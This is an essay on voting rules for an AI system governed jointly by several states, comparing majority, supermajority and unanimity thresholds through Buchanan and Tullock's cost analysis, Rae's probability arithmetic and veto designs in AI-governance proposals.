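# Unanimity, holdouts and amendment thresholds in jointly governed AI systems

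## Sharing one AI: what is voted on, and the two costs of any voting rule

A jointly governed AI system is one that several parties, such as states or companies, control together, so that none may alter it alone. The parties need a voting rule, which fixes how many of them must agree before the system changes. They will use it often, because developers continue to retrain an AI model, fix its faults, rewrite the principles it follows, and widen or narrow what people may do with it. Any of these changes can benefit some parties and hurt others. If only a few parties must agree, the rest will sometimes have to live with changes they opposed, but if all must agree, any one of them can block a change that the others want.

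Plans for shared systems already exist. European countries have agreed to found a public-private laboratory for frontier models, which should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion to start, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends that mid-sized "bridge powers" pool data and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the fullest plan for voting. It proposes a coalition to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The coalition would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the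 Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

### Nine members and three kinds of update

Voting rules are easier to compare in a simpler body, also of nine members, where each member has one vote. The members own one AI model and all use the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. An update is any change they agree to make to the weights, the model's written principles, its safety limits or its permitted uses.

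Some updates are safety fixes, such as closing off a way testers found to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack. All nine members usually gain from such a fix, though not equally, since a member that uses the model to probe its own networks for weaknesses may lose a tool. Changes to permitted uses divide the members more, as when one wants the model for military planning and another wants that use barred. The most far-reaching updates alter the alignment target, meaning the values and rules the AI is trained to follow, which developers often write down as a constitution or model specification. Such a change can alter the model's answers on almost any subject, including ones nobody had in mind when they voted.

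The nine members need to vote only on what must be the same for all of them. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, describes a small shared network in which each party's corrections sit in units reserved for that party and change no decision about anyone else's items. This works because the corrections concern separate subjects, such as one manufacturer's components. An alignment target is harder to divide, and a safety limit does little if it exempts one member, so the nine have to vote on both.

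When a vote fails, the status quo (the version and rules already in force) continues. No voting rule is therefore neutral between changing the AI and leaving it alone, because members who want an update must collect enough yes votes, while members content with the current version only have to prevent that.

The rules differ in how many yes votes are enough:

- **Simple majority.** An update passes with more than half the members, here five of nine.
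- **Supermajority, or k of n.** An update passes if at least k of the n members agree, where k is more than a bare majority and less than all. For nine members k can be six, seven or eight.
- **Unanimity.** An update passes only if all nine agree, so each member has a veto.

If an update needs the votes of k out of n members, any n − k + 1 members can block it. In a group of nine, that is five members under simple majority, three under a seven-of-nine rule, and one under unanimity. The members also need an amendment threshold, which is the number who must agree to change the basic rules, including the voting rule. It may differ from the threshold for ordinary updates.

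Votes need not be equal. In Forethought's plan, they are proportional to each member's investment, and the United States would hold 52% of them. It could therefore decide alone wherever a simple majority is enough, which Forethought defends as politically realistic and quicker. Major decisions, including those on alignment targets, deployment and the release of weights, would require two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members (six of nine). Because the effect of a threshold depends on who holds the votes, the discussion below assumes equal votes.

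### Why a bare majority worries the other four

Suppose the shared AI yields nine units of benefit a year and updates can shift that benefit between members, for instance by giving some of them priority on computing time. Under simple majority, any five members can take all of it, 1.8 units each, and leave the other four with nothing. The four can then offer one of the five 2.5 units to switch sides, and split the remaining 6.5 among themselves, about 1.6 each. That makes a new majority of five, which reverses the first update, and the members it drops can do the same in turn. Econlib's *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter from a 1962 book by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, works through the same problem with three voters, any two of whom can take everything from the third. Members of today's majority therefore have reason to fear the rule, as the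 minority does. Unanimity ends the cycle because no group can pass an update without everyone else's consent.

In a pure contest over shares, a higher threshold short of unanimity would not do as well as unanimity. Game theorists call a division stable, or "in the core", if no winning group, meaning one able to pass an update by itself, could do better by replacing it. *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (2014) explains that voting games of this kind have a stable division only if at least one player belongs to every winning group. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) applies this result to countries bargaining over a common agreement. When any eight of nine members can pass an update, no member belongs to every winning group, and the other eight can vote to take any member's share. However, the result covers only the division of a fixed prize. No group has a reason to undo a safety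 fix that helps everyone, and a high threshold still makes it harder to organise a vote to take someone's share.

O'Hare saw the cycle in a small test on synthetic data, in which three parties voted on edits to a shared decision rule. Under a two-of-three majority rule, two parties passed an edit that did not affect them but harmed the third. When two parties held opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn, so the model switched back and forth and ended with whichever passed last. Under unanimity, when the parties' records contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 random cases. The test used only three parties and a toy network, so it cannot show how often states would behave this way, but it does show both faults in an actual shared model.

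### External cost and decision cost

In chapter 6 of *The Calculus of Consent*, available on Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock treat choosing a voting rule as a comparison of costs. They imagine one member choosing a rule before it knows which proposals will come up. The member expects to win some votes and lose others but can't predict which, so it looks for the rule that will cost it least over all the decisions.

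External cost is the loss a member expects from decisions taken against its will. It is greatest if any one member can order an update on behalf of everyone. The book's example is a town where any resident may have a street repaired at the general taxpayer's expense: each orders repairs to his own street, counts only his own share of the bill, and the town spends far too much on roads. Nine members who could each order training runs at common expense would do much the same. As the required number rises, fewer unwelcome updates get through and external cost falls. At unanimity it reaches zero, since a member will not vote for something that harms it. (This is a claim about costs, separate from the moral argument that nobody should be bound without consenting.)

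The losers' losses can exceed the winners' gains. In the three-voter chapter, each voter starts with a third of the group's wealth, and a road project returns only five sixths of what it costs. Two voters can still pass it, charge everyone, and repair only their own roads. Those two each end with 5/12 of the original wealth, up from 4/12, and the third ends with nothing. The loser could prevent this waste by buying off the majority, but only if the rules allow side payments (money or other concessions in return for votes).

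External costs are zero under unanimity only if members can also recognise a harmful update, which is a strong assumption for AI. In O'Hare's test, all three parties approved a shifted limit that fell in a gap in one party's records, and the edit then broke as many cases as it fixed. Members can't veto harms they don't detect in time, and nobody can fully predict how a large model will behave after retraining, so some external cost probably remains even under unanimity.

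Decision cost is the total burden on members of reaching agreement, including time, effort and delay. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of bargains never made. If eight members would gain from a safety fix and the ninth blocks it, the continuing harm from the unrepaired fault is a larger part of the decision cost than the meetings. Leaving out lost bargains would make the decision cost of unanimity look much lower than it is, because a negotiation that collapses on the first day takes hardly any time.

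Decision cost rises with the required number of votes, and it rises steeply near unanimity because members become harder to replace. Under simple majority, a proposer needs five yes votes from nine members, so it can replace a member that demands too much with one of the other four. Under eight of nine, the proposer has one spare. Under unanimity it has none, so each member holds what the two economists call "a monopoly of an essential resource", its consent, and can try to claim the whole gain from the update in exchange for its vote. They thought unanimity may not be unduly expensive in a small group, but that the cost of bargaining for it might approach infinity in a group of substantial size.

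The difficulty of reaching agreement therefore depends less on how many people must agree than on how many others could take their place. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, compares a group whose members must all agree with a larger group in which the same number forms a majority. Five members who must all agree will bargain harder than any five out of nine, although both rules require five yes votes. The chapter's practical example is a zoning rule under which owners of 20% of the nearby property could block an exception to the local building plan. Consent from 80% is much easier to get than consent from everyone. Even a stubborn owner who is offered some compensation hesitates to refuse it, for fear that too few neighbours will join the protest. The theory predicts only that agreement gets harder as the required share rises, and experiments are needed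 to show how much harder.

On this account, the best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. Nothing in the argument favours simple majority. For five of nine to be special, one of the cost curves would need to bend sharply at the halfway point, and Buchanan and Tullock say that anyone who claims such a bend must prove it. The halfway point does matter in at least one way. If four of nine were enough, two separate groups of four could pass contradictory updates on the same day. This is a reason to require at least five votes, but not a reason to prefer five to a higher threshold.

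### A worked example

An example with invented numbers and arbitrary units shows the trade-off. Let k be the number of members who must agree. Suppose external cost is (9 − k)², which falls to zero at k = 9, and decision cost is 24/(10 − k), which rises slowly at first and then quickly.

| Members who must agree (k) | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
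| 5 | 16 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | **12** | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 12 | 13 | **14** |
| 9 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Requiring seven of nine votes gives the lowest total cost. Moving from six to seven cuts external cost by 5 units and adds only 2 units of decision cost. Moving from seven to eight raises the total, because it cuts external cost by 3 units and adds 4 units of decision cost. The step from eight to nine is the worst in the table, since it removes the last unit of external cost but adds 12 units of decision cost.

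If unwelcome updates do twice the damage, the best threshold rises to eight, as the last column shows. With these curves, external cost would have to be over twelve times its original level before unanimity gave the lowest total. Now suppose delay is very harmful, as it may be when an update fixes a fault that attackers are already exploiting, and decision cost is four times as high at every threshold. The totals for five, six and seven are then 35.2, 33 and 36, so six is best. The same nine members might therefore sensibly use different thresholds for different kinds of update. Buchanan and Tullock reached that conclusion too, and reserved the most demanding rules for decisions that could strip people of established rights.

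A member can also decline to share an AI. Suppose it expects that going alone, with a weaker model and the whole bill to pay, would cost it 14 units. Sharing would then leave it better off under a threshold of seven or eight of nine, at a cost of 12 or 13, but not under simple majority or unanimity. If going alone would cost only 11, it would not join under any threshold in the table.

### When the curves have another shape

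The single low point at seven comes from the formulas. Nguyen (2024) points out in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* that the usual result, a single best threshold between the extremes, depends on how the cost curves bend. External cost has to fall quickly at first and then level off, and decision cost has to rise faster and faster, but neither is certain.

If eight members are as likely as five to impose a hostile rewriting of the alignment target, a member's expected loss from it is the same under every rule except unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock drew nearly this curve for decisions that threaten property rights. If the loss is 30 units and decision cost is as before, the totals from five to nine are 34.8, 36, 38, 42 and 24. The total now rises until eight and then drops at unanimity, which is the best rule. If the loss is 15 units, the totals are 19.8, 21, 23, 27 and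 24, and simple majority is best. A supermajority short of unanimity is not best in either case, because it raises the decision cost without reducing the expected loss.

Decision cost may also not curve as expected. Nguyen suggests that a hesitant member may be easier to persuade once most of the others have signed, in which case the last few votes are not the hardest to win. If both curves bend the opposite way from what is expected, total cost is lowest either under unanimity or with no collective choice at all, where each member runs its own AI. If raising the threshold always adds exactly as much decision cost as it gains in protection, all thresholds have the same total cost, and the members must choose between them on other grounds.

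According to the chapter on decision-making costs, when members' values differ sharply, agreement is harder to reach and being outvoted does more harm. Near-unanimity would make decisions too difficult for such a group, while a lower threshold would leave members too exposed to decisions they oppose. The chapter therefore recommends deciding fewer things together. On that reasoning, nine states with little in common might share a short list of safety limits and leave the rest of the model's behaviour to each member.

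The model also depends on members not knowing who will lose. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance where lasting coalitions form and one of them has a clear advantage from the start. A state that expects to be among the outvoted four every time has a much higher external cost than the average member, and will prefer a much higher threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point about votes on rules that devices built into AI chips would enforce. A large enough bloc could pass a rule that slows the type of chip or model that one state relies on. Major states would therefore have a strong incentive to negotiate something close to a veto, and would settle for a supermajority only if they were unsure enough which state the others might one day turn against.

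## The case for requiring everyone's consent

A state that asks for a veto over a shared AI wants much the same protection that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted for taxpayers in 1896. Wicksell thought it would seem "a blatant injustice if someone should be forced to contribute" to an activity that does not serve his interests, or even works against them (quoted in English in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He proposed requiring every taxpayer to approve a public service along with its cost, so that nobody pays more for it than he thinks it is worth. Wicksell let each person judge his own benefit, as *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains, and held that someone who values a service at least as highly as its price has no grounds for complaint.

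Wicksell settled for three quarters or seven eighths of the votes because full unanimity would have made public spending too hard to arrange, according to the reference entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*. For the nine members of a shared AI, that means seven or eight votes. James Buchanan made the stricter argument. He found Wicksell's untranslated dissertation in a Chicago library in 1948, as Essential Scholars (2023) recounts, and later developed its ideas with Gordon Tullock.

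### Unanimity as a test of who gains

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. In chapter 7 of *The Calculus of Consent*, available on Econlib as *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that only unanimous agreement can show that a change meets this definition. An outside expert cannot weigh one person's gain against another's loss without making a judgement that others may reject, but can observe whether people accept the change when they are free to refuse it. Buchanan and Tullock therefore treat an adviser's claim that a proposal will benefit everyone as a hypothesis to be tested by a vote. Unanimous agreement supports the hypothesis, and a failure to agree tends to refute it.

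Suppose engineers tell the nine members that new weights score higher on average across a set of tests. The new weights could still be worse for one member, such as a state whose hospitals use the model in a language the new version handles less well. That state is likely to notice, and under unanimity the other eight have to deal with its complaint. Under simple majority, they can pass the update with five votes and never learn whether the complaint was justified.

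In *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?*, Buchanan uses the example of a public beach. In theory, a town should enlarge the beach until the value of a small addition, summed over all residents, equals the extra cost of maintenance. The formula doesn't show how much residents value the beach, and Buchanan thought Wicksell's approach was more useful for finding that out.

A yes vote is better evidence of a member's interests than a no vote, because a member that would benefit from an update may still refuse in the hope of being paid to agree. A unanimity rule will therefore block some good updates.

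Buchanan and Tullock used unanimity to test whether a decision leaves anyone worse off, but they kept that test separate from the choice of a voting rule. A group may sensibly use majority rule for routine business to save time and effort, knowing that some decisions will leave somebody worse off. All its members might even vote for such an arrangement. But Buchanan and Tullock held that a lower threshold never produces better decisions than unanimity and only makes them easier to reach. They thought political writers were wrong to treat majority rule, rather than unanimity, as the ideal, since majority rule was at best "one among many practical expedients".

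### Paying members for their consent

Few updates, as first drafted, would help all nine members, so a rule that passed only those would pass very little. Buchanan and Tullock answer that the members who gain can compensate those who lose. Their example is a factory whose smoke dirties the homes around it. The owners would vote against having to install a filter because it would cost them money. But if the smoke does more harm than the filter costs, a tax on the residents can pay for the filter and still leave them better off, so everyone can vote for it. They conclude that if no such scheme could win every vote, even if bargaining were free and effortless, the problem was "only apparent and not real".

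The same arithmetic applies to an update that adds a safety limit. Suppose the limit is worth 3 units to each of eight members but leaves the ninth 10 units worse off, because it removes a tool the ninth relies on. The eight gain 24 units in total, so the group's net gain is 14. If each of the eight pays the ninth 1.5 units, the ninth receives 12 and ends up 2 ahead, while the others keep 1.5 each.

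This works for any number of members and any pattern of gains. Let gᵢ be member i's gain, with a loss counted as negative, and let G be the sum of all n gains. If each member receives a payment of G/n − gᵢ, or pays when that figure is negative, the payments add up to zero and every member ends with G/n. So whenever G is positive, at least one package leaves everyone better off. When G is negative, no package can do so, because side payments only redistribute the gains.

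Unanimity would also stop wasteful updates, like the road project that two of three voters could pass at the third's expense. The winners gain too little to buy the loser's consent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis often requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, but Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* notes that under a veto they actually have to.

As Buchanan and Tullock openly state, this argument holds only if finding and agreeing on the package takes few resources. In the safety-limit example, the members can spend at most 14 units on negotiation before the update stops being worthwhile. Some of that goes on working out how much each member would lose from the update. The ninth member knows most about its own loss and has a reason to exaggerate it. Any payment between 10 and 24 units would leave both sides better off, so they have a wide range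 to argue over. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the gain such arguments use up in practice, and whether they sometimes save a group from hasty deals.

Some losses may be impossible to compensate. A state that thinks a new alignment target violates its religious law might refuse any sum, in which case no compensation package would win its consent. The group would then have no proof, by Buchanan and Tullock's test, that the update is an improvement. The other eight members may find that hard to accept if the update also fixes a dangerous fault.

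### Does an alignment target belong with basic rights?

Members might want a veto over some decisions even if it makes bargaining slow. In chapter 6 of *The Calculus of Consent* (available on Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock set apart decisions that "modify or restrict the structure of individual human or property rights" after a community has defined and accepted them. The possible damage is so severe that a person would rather sit through long negotiations than risk it. Without a rule close to unanimity, he may prefer to keep the matter out of collective hands, even if he gives up some benefits. Buchanan and Tullock put ordinary public business, such as schooling, fire safety and mosquito control, in a different category, where lower thresholds make sense.

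There is a fair case for grouping a shared AI's alignment target with the basic rights. Members may come to rely on it much as they rely on law. For example, a ministry that uses the model to assess benefit claims has arranged its work around how the model treats applicants, and a rewritten target could change thousands of decisions at once. An outvoted member could not easily reverse the change or claim damages, and might not see its full effects for months. In the worst case, the AI could put a rival bloc's interests first under the new target.

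However, much of an alignment target does not resemble a right. Developers revise these documents often, and changing how bluntly the model answers medical questions is little like confiscation. Buchanan and Tullock's category also covers only rights that the community has already defined, and nine states may never have agreed on what a vague phrase in the target guarantees them. Blocking a revision can harm members too if the old target contains a mistake.

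It seems better to set the amendment threshold clause by clause than to protect the whole document equally. There is a good case for requiring near-unanimity to change a promise that the AI will not help one member spy on another, or that it will serve all nine members on equal terms, but not to change an instruction about tone. Sorting the clauses would be hard, because training a model to follow one new clause can change its behaviour in other areas, and the members would also have to agree on who decides which kind of clause a proposal affects.

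Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, gives a more general reason to lean towards unanimity. Members take on decision costs voluntarily when they negotiate, whereas external costs are imposed on them by other members. Buchanan and Tullock add the two together, which treats a loss from long meetings as no better or worse than an equal loss from an unwelcome vote. Anyone who thinks coercion is bad in itself should give external costs more weight. Brennan adds that a member's gains from outvoting others should not simply cancel its losses from being outvoted, just as the profits of a community of thieves do not reduce the amount of theft.

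Brennan's argument therefore supports a higher threshold than Buchanan and Tullock's sum does. But as the nine-member example showed, it supports giving every member a veto only if coercion is far worse than delay.

### Vetoes in proposals for governing AI

Some proposals for international control of AI already include vetoes. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a basic design in *Part III* of their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which are devices on AI chips that enforce rules. In this design, a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign any new set of rules before the chips will accept it. Aarne and Petrie want each rule to reflect real international agreement about a risk rather than one group's political aims. A veto would also protect a state that leads in AI from rules meant to force it to share its technology.

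Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring everyone's consent lets the state most willing to take risks set the level of caution for all, because a new restriction passes only if every approver thinks the danger justifies it. Adding approvers protects better against abuse, but it slows decisions and makes it more likely that at least one approver will tolerate a great deal of risk. For smaller states, they suggest that a bloc could act as one approver.

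Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility of a much stronger veto, without recommending it. If the rules on the chips expire and the approvers cannot agree on new ones, the chips could lock, which would let any approver stop the whole industry. AI development would then continue only with the consent of every major power. They say this requirement could be seen as justified, since the technology may threaten humanity's existence. They think the veto would be more feasible if it covered only chips used for AI research and left finished systems running.

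If each state can veto new restrictions, development continues until all of them agree to limit it, so the boldest state gets its way. The most cautious state gets its way if each can instead veto development, because work stops until all agree to continue. Liberty Matters argues that Buchanan and Tullock's own theory implies the second arrangement, because people can hold a veto over an action only if it is forbidden until everyone allows it. A unanimity rule can therefore favour either side of a dispute over AI risk, depending on what happens when the vote fails.

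*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The ban is meant to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than people before it is safe to do so. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Amending the articles would require consensus on the Council, which Scher and colleagues say would help the agreement withstand short-term pressure to loosen its limits. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and most parties to the treaty would have no veto. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve changes. While the Council has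 two members, a simple majority and unanimity both require two votes, so the difference between them would matter only if the Council grew.

Under Article III, a Coalition Technical Body can change definitions and safeguard procedures without an amendment, although any Council member can veto its decisions. This is faster than amending the treaty, which requires active agreement, because a change can go ahead if nobody objects. When delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor, or the boundaries of banned research.

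An emergency change of this kind lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Since the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could end the change by withholding approval. Article III also gives Council members a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a member could use that veto within the 30 days. If a member could, the emergency power would be weak against a determined objector. Consensus would make limits hard to tighten as well as to loosen, so one Council member could keep a training limit in place after better algorithms had made it too generous.

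A veto can also be limited to stated grounds. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose that universities, funders and other institutions should be able to block the transfer or use of AI research, mainly to prevent military uses. Predefined conditions, such as credible signs of military integration or a violation of international law, would trigger the veto. A committee would make the decision, and there would be a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. They point to the boards that can stop a medical study on human subjects before it begins. In their simple model, a chain of six institutions enforces about 13% of its responsibilities without a veto and 100% with one. The 100% is an assumption, so the model is not evidence that vetoes work.

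In a shared AI, a limited veto might cover only updates that remove a safety limit or reduce one member's access, so that no member could hold up a routine fix to demand payment. But somebody has to decide which updates qualify. An objecting member with that power could block any update, while a majority could override any veto by ruling that the update doesn't qualify. The members would therefore need an appeals body that no bloc controls.

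### Consent when the alternative is worse

A yes vote shows that a member prefers an update to what will happen without it, but the member may still have had no fair choice. Suppose the first version of the shared AI serves eight members well but works badly for a ninth, which has already shut down its own model. An update that gives the ninth a little and the others a great deal would win all nine votes. It would be a Pareto improvement, but the ninth would have agreed largely because it had no alternative. The eight might also threaten to cut the ninth's computing time unless it accepted an update that harmed it. Unanimity also protects members that benefit from an unfair start, because they can veto any reform.

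Buchanan takes up this problem in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his later book *The Limits of Liberty*. "We start from here", he writes, because any reform has to begin with the rules already in force. He denies that this is a defence of those rules, and thinks that people in a privileged position would sometimes agree to give up part of it. In his example, two people would hold 10 and 2 units if they had to fight for everything, and a disarmament deal gives them 15 and 7. Later, the richer one comes to believe that a fight would leave them with 6 each. He may then accept a new division of 13 and 9, because he no longer trusts the old one to last.

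The example shows how a reform can pass under unanimity, but it does not really answer the objection. The richer person gives way because he fears what the other could do, so the outcome depends on bargaining strength. A member with a just complaint but no threat to make could wait indefinitely. Buchanan deliberately kept justice out of his analysis as far as he could, but Wicksell's rule, as Brennan points out, presupposed that property was justly distributed before the voting began.

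For a shared AI, Wicksell's condition would apply to the founding terms, including the first version of the model, each member's share of computing time, and what a member may take with it if it leaves. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would risk sabotage or even military strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence. Those terms serve the treaty's purpose, but they would leave a state little choice except to stay.

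Unanimous consent is good evidence that an update improves on the status quo, but much weaker evidence that its terms are fair. It would be better evidence of fairness if members could not worsen one another's position before a vote and each had a tolerable alternative to staying. A right to leave with a working copy of the model would provide that alternative, but it would also give the weights to a state no longer bound by the group's safety limits.

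## The case for majority rule

When one of nine members vetoes a safety fix, the other eight go on using a model with a known fault. Buchanan and Tullock count that harm as a decision cost, which Brennan describes as a burden that members take on voluntarily. The eight might disagree, since they voted to remove the fault and remain exposed to it because another member refused. Their position is similar to that of an outvoted member who has to live with a change it opposed.

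In *Political Argument* (1965), the philosopher Brian Barry objected to *The Calculus of Consent* on the grounds that blocking a change can impose an external cost as easily as passing one, so unanimity does not reduce that cost to zero. His example, which the essay *Political Equality* retells, is a vote on smoking among five people in a train compartment. If smoking is allowed until all five agree to ban it, one smoker can make the other four breathe smoke for the whole journey. If it is banned until all five agree to allow it, one objector can stop the other four from smoking. In both cases the veto helps whoever the starting rule already favours, an advantage that a simple majority vote gives to neither side.

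The political scientist Douglas Rae went further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), arguing that no voting rule can give everybody a right of consent. A group that considers an update must either adopt it or leave things as they are, so if one member wants the update and another opposes it, one of them will have to live under an outcome it never accepted. In Rae's deliberately harsh example, a veto entitles someone to keep a twenty-seventh fur coat when selling it could feed another person's sick child. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, whose politics were very different, came to a similar view. In a passage that the Mises Institute discusses, he called the unanimity rule "a fallacious support for the status quo", whatever the status quo is.

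Barry's argument shows that members can't assume inaction is harmless. The case for majority rule also requires unwanted inaction to be about as bad as unwanted change, which the argument doesn't show.

### How often a member gets its way

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which rule a member should want before it knows what proposals will come up or which side it will take. He suggested the rule under which the group's decision most often matches the member's preference. A member can lose by supporting a change that the group rejects or by opposing one that the group adopts, and Rae counted the two as equally bad.

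Suppose each of the nine members favours a given update with probability one half, independently of the others. Let d be the chance that one particular member's vote decides the result. This happens when exactly k − 1 of the other eight vote yes. If its vote decides, the member certainly gets its way. If not, the other eight have settled the matter between them, and their result matches the member's preference half the time. The member's overall chance of getting its way is therefore

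d + (1 − d)/2 = ½ + d/2.

The other eight members can vote in 256 equally likely ways. Under simple majority, the member's vote is decisive when they split four to four, which happens in 70 of the 256 cases, so d is 0.273 and the member gets its way with probability 0.637. Under seven of nine, its vote is decisive when exactly six of the others vote yes, which happens in 28 cases and gives a probability of 0.555. Under unanimity, all eight others must vote yes, which happens in only one case and gives a probability of 0.502, slightly better than a coin toss.

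| Members who must agree (k) | Member gets its way | Unwanted change | Unwanted inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 7.2% | 31.8% |
| 7 | 55.5% | 1.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 51.6% | 0.2% | 48.2% |
| 9 | 50.2% | 0% | 49.8% |

Unanimity prevents all unwanted change, but it also blocks nearly everything a member favours, since each member favours only half of all updates and the rate of unwanted inaction is 49.8%. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved under the same assumptions that simple majority gives a member the best odds of getting its way in a committee of any size. Rae's intuition was that a stricter rule lets a minority voting no defeat a majority voting yes, and a laxer rule lets a minority voting yes defeat a majority voting no, whereas simple majority never disappoints more than half the members at once.

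In general, Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about the halfway point, but Rae noticed that they had also guessed that simple majority would tend to have the lowest cost in circumstances much like these. His argument also doesn't depend on majority rule being quick, which is the more familiar defence. The textbook chapter *Majority rule* points out that a committee caught in a voting cycle may not decide quickly.

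### Blocs and permanent minorities

States rarely vote independently. Allies vote together, and members that sell AI chips may line up against members that buy them. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives a version of the theorem that doesn't require independence. Whatever the pattern of votes, simple majority gives members the highest average chance of getting their way, because it satisfies the larger group in each vote. In a body of nine, a two-thirds rule changes the result only when exactly five members vote yes. The proposal then fails, which satisfies four members instead of five.

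The gap can be much wider under unanimity. Suppose the nine take turns being the lone objector, so that every update has eight supporters. Each member then gets its way in only one vote out of nine, and all of them would do better under a rule that always made the opposite decision. Nakada and colleagues prove that when an odd number of members have equal votes, simple majority is the only rule that guarantees, for any pattern of votes, that at least one member gets its way more than half the time.

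These results are averages, so they don't show whether the same minority always loses. If a fixed bloc of five opposes a fixed bloc of four on everything, simple majority gives the five their way every time and the four never, so members get their way in 5/9 of votes on average, or 0.556. Under a seven-of-nine rule nothing would pass, and if each bloc wants change half the time, every member gets its way in half the votes. A member that doesn't know which bloc it will join might still choose simple majority for the better average, but a member that already knows it belongs to the four has no reason to.

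Majority rule also encourages blocs to form. Rae calculated that each member of a five-person committee gets its way 11/16 of the time under simple majority. If three members hold a private vote first and then all support the result, their chances rise to 12/16. In a group of nine, five members who settle their position by majority vote among themselves and then vote together raise their chances from 0.637 to 0.688. The other four members' chances fall to 0.5 because their votes no longer affect the outcome. It is therefore doubtful that even nine states with no initial alliances would keep voting independently.

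A state that is unsure of its future position could still consent to majority rule when it joins. A Liberty Fund essay (2013) compares this choice to joining a business or a sports club. Members accept the whole constitution voluntarily, and because circumstances will change, it is prudent to let fewer than all of them alter some of its rules. This answers part of the complaint that majorities bind people without their consent. But Nakada and colleagues describe how agreement on a voting rule can rest on incompatible beliefs. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may both welcome a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it, so at least one side will discover after signing that it was wrong.

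A majority of states also faces a practical limit on what it can impose. Rae observed that consensus tends to be self-enforcing in alliances between approximate equals, and in the European Economic Community of the 1960s and 1970s, because a dissatisfied member could leave and deprive the others of the gains from cooperation. National governments avoid this problem because they can compel dissenters, tolerate a few defections or find other people to do the work. If the shared AI depends on one member's chip factories, five votes will not be enough to override that member, even if the founding agreement allows it.

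### Large gains and small losses

Rae's measure gives a trivial defeat the same weight as a ruinous one. Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, looked instead at total gains and objected that unanimity can block a project that benefits most people greatly while harming a few slightly. Suppose an update gains eight members 4 units each and the ninth loses 1 unit. The group gains 31 units in total. A member equally likely to be any of the nine would expect to gain about 3.4 units, and so would want such updates to pass, but under unanimity the ninth can veto this one.

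In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg accept that such a member would want the project, but reply that Guttman overlooked compensation. Compensation could in principle win every vote for any project with a positive total gain, though the members might not agree on the payments.

Compensation can also prevent bad outcomes under majority rule. If an update gives five members 1 unit each and leaves the other four 3 units worse off each, it passes under simple majority and the group loses 7 units overall. The four could pay each of the five 1.5 units to drop it, for a total of 7.5 units, which is less than the 12 they would otherwise lose. If bargaining were free and members kept their deals, either rule could lead to the update that is best for the group as a whole. Under unanimity, however, members that want a change have to pay those it would hurt to accept it,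 while under majority rule the members it would hurt have to pay the majority to drop it. Majority rule therefore gives a majority a reason to propose harmful updates just to collect the payments, so members that expect to be in the minority have good reason to prefer a veto.

*The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) notes that if the winners never pay the losers, Guttman's test amounts to the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which requires only that the winners could compensate them. Rae thought this abandoned the idea of consent, since it lets one person impose a loss on another merely because he could have afforded to compensate him.

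Unanimity can also block updates that need no compensation. In Dougherty and colleagues' model, voters act on what they believe a proposal will do for them, and some groups systematically misjudge this. In one example, a group's members would gain 0.3 on average from a tax rule but underestimate the benefit by 0.4, so they expect to lose 0.1 and will probably vote no. The more votes a voting rule requires, the more easily a few mistaken voters can defeat a proposal that would leave everyone better off. Lower thresholds therefore seem to have a real advantage for a shared AI, whose members will often have to vote on changes whose effects they can't predict well. But majorities also make mistakes, and a low threshold makes it easier for those mistakes to become policy.

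### When one defeat is permanent

Defenders of unanimity can accept Rae's arithmetic and still reject majority rule for a powerful shared AI. Counting wins and losses makes sense when the losses are separate and of similar size. If a member is outvoted on a third of the decisions about the model's tone or computing schedules, its wins on the other two thirds compensate for those losses. But five of the nine members might retrain the AI to put their interests first when the other four already depend on it to run their power grids and write their security software. The four might never regain enough influence to reverse the decision, and winning later votes on minor matters would do little to compensate them.

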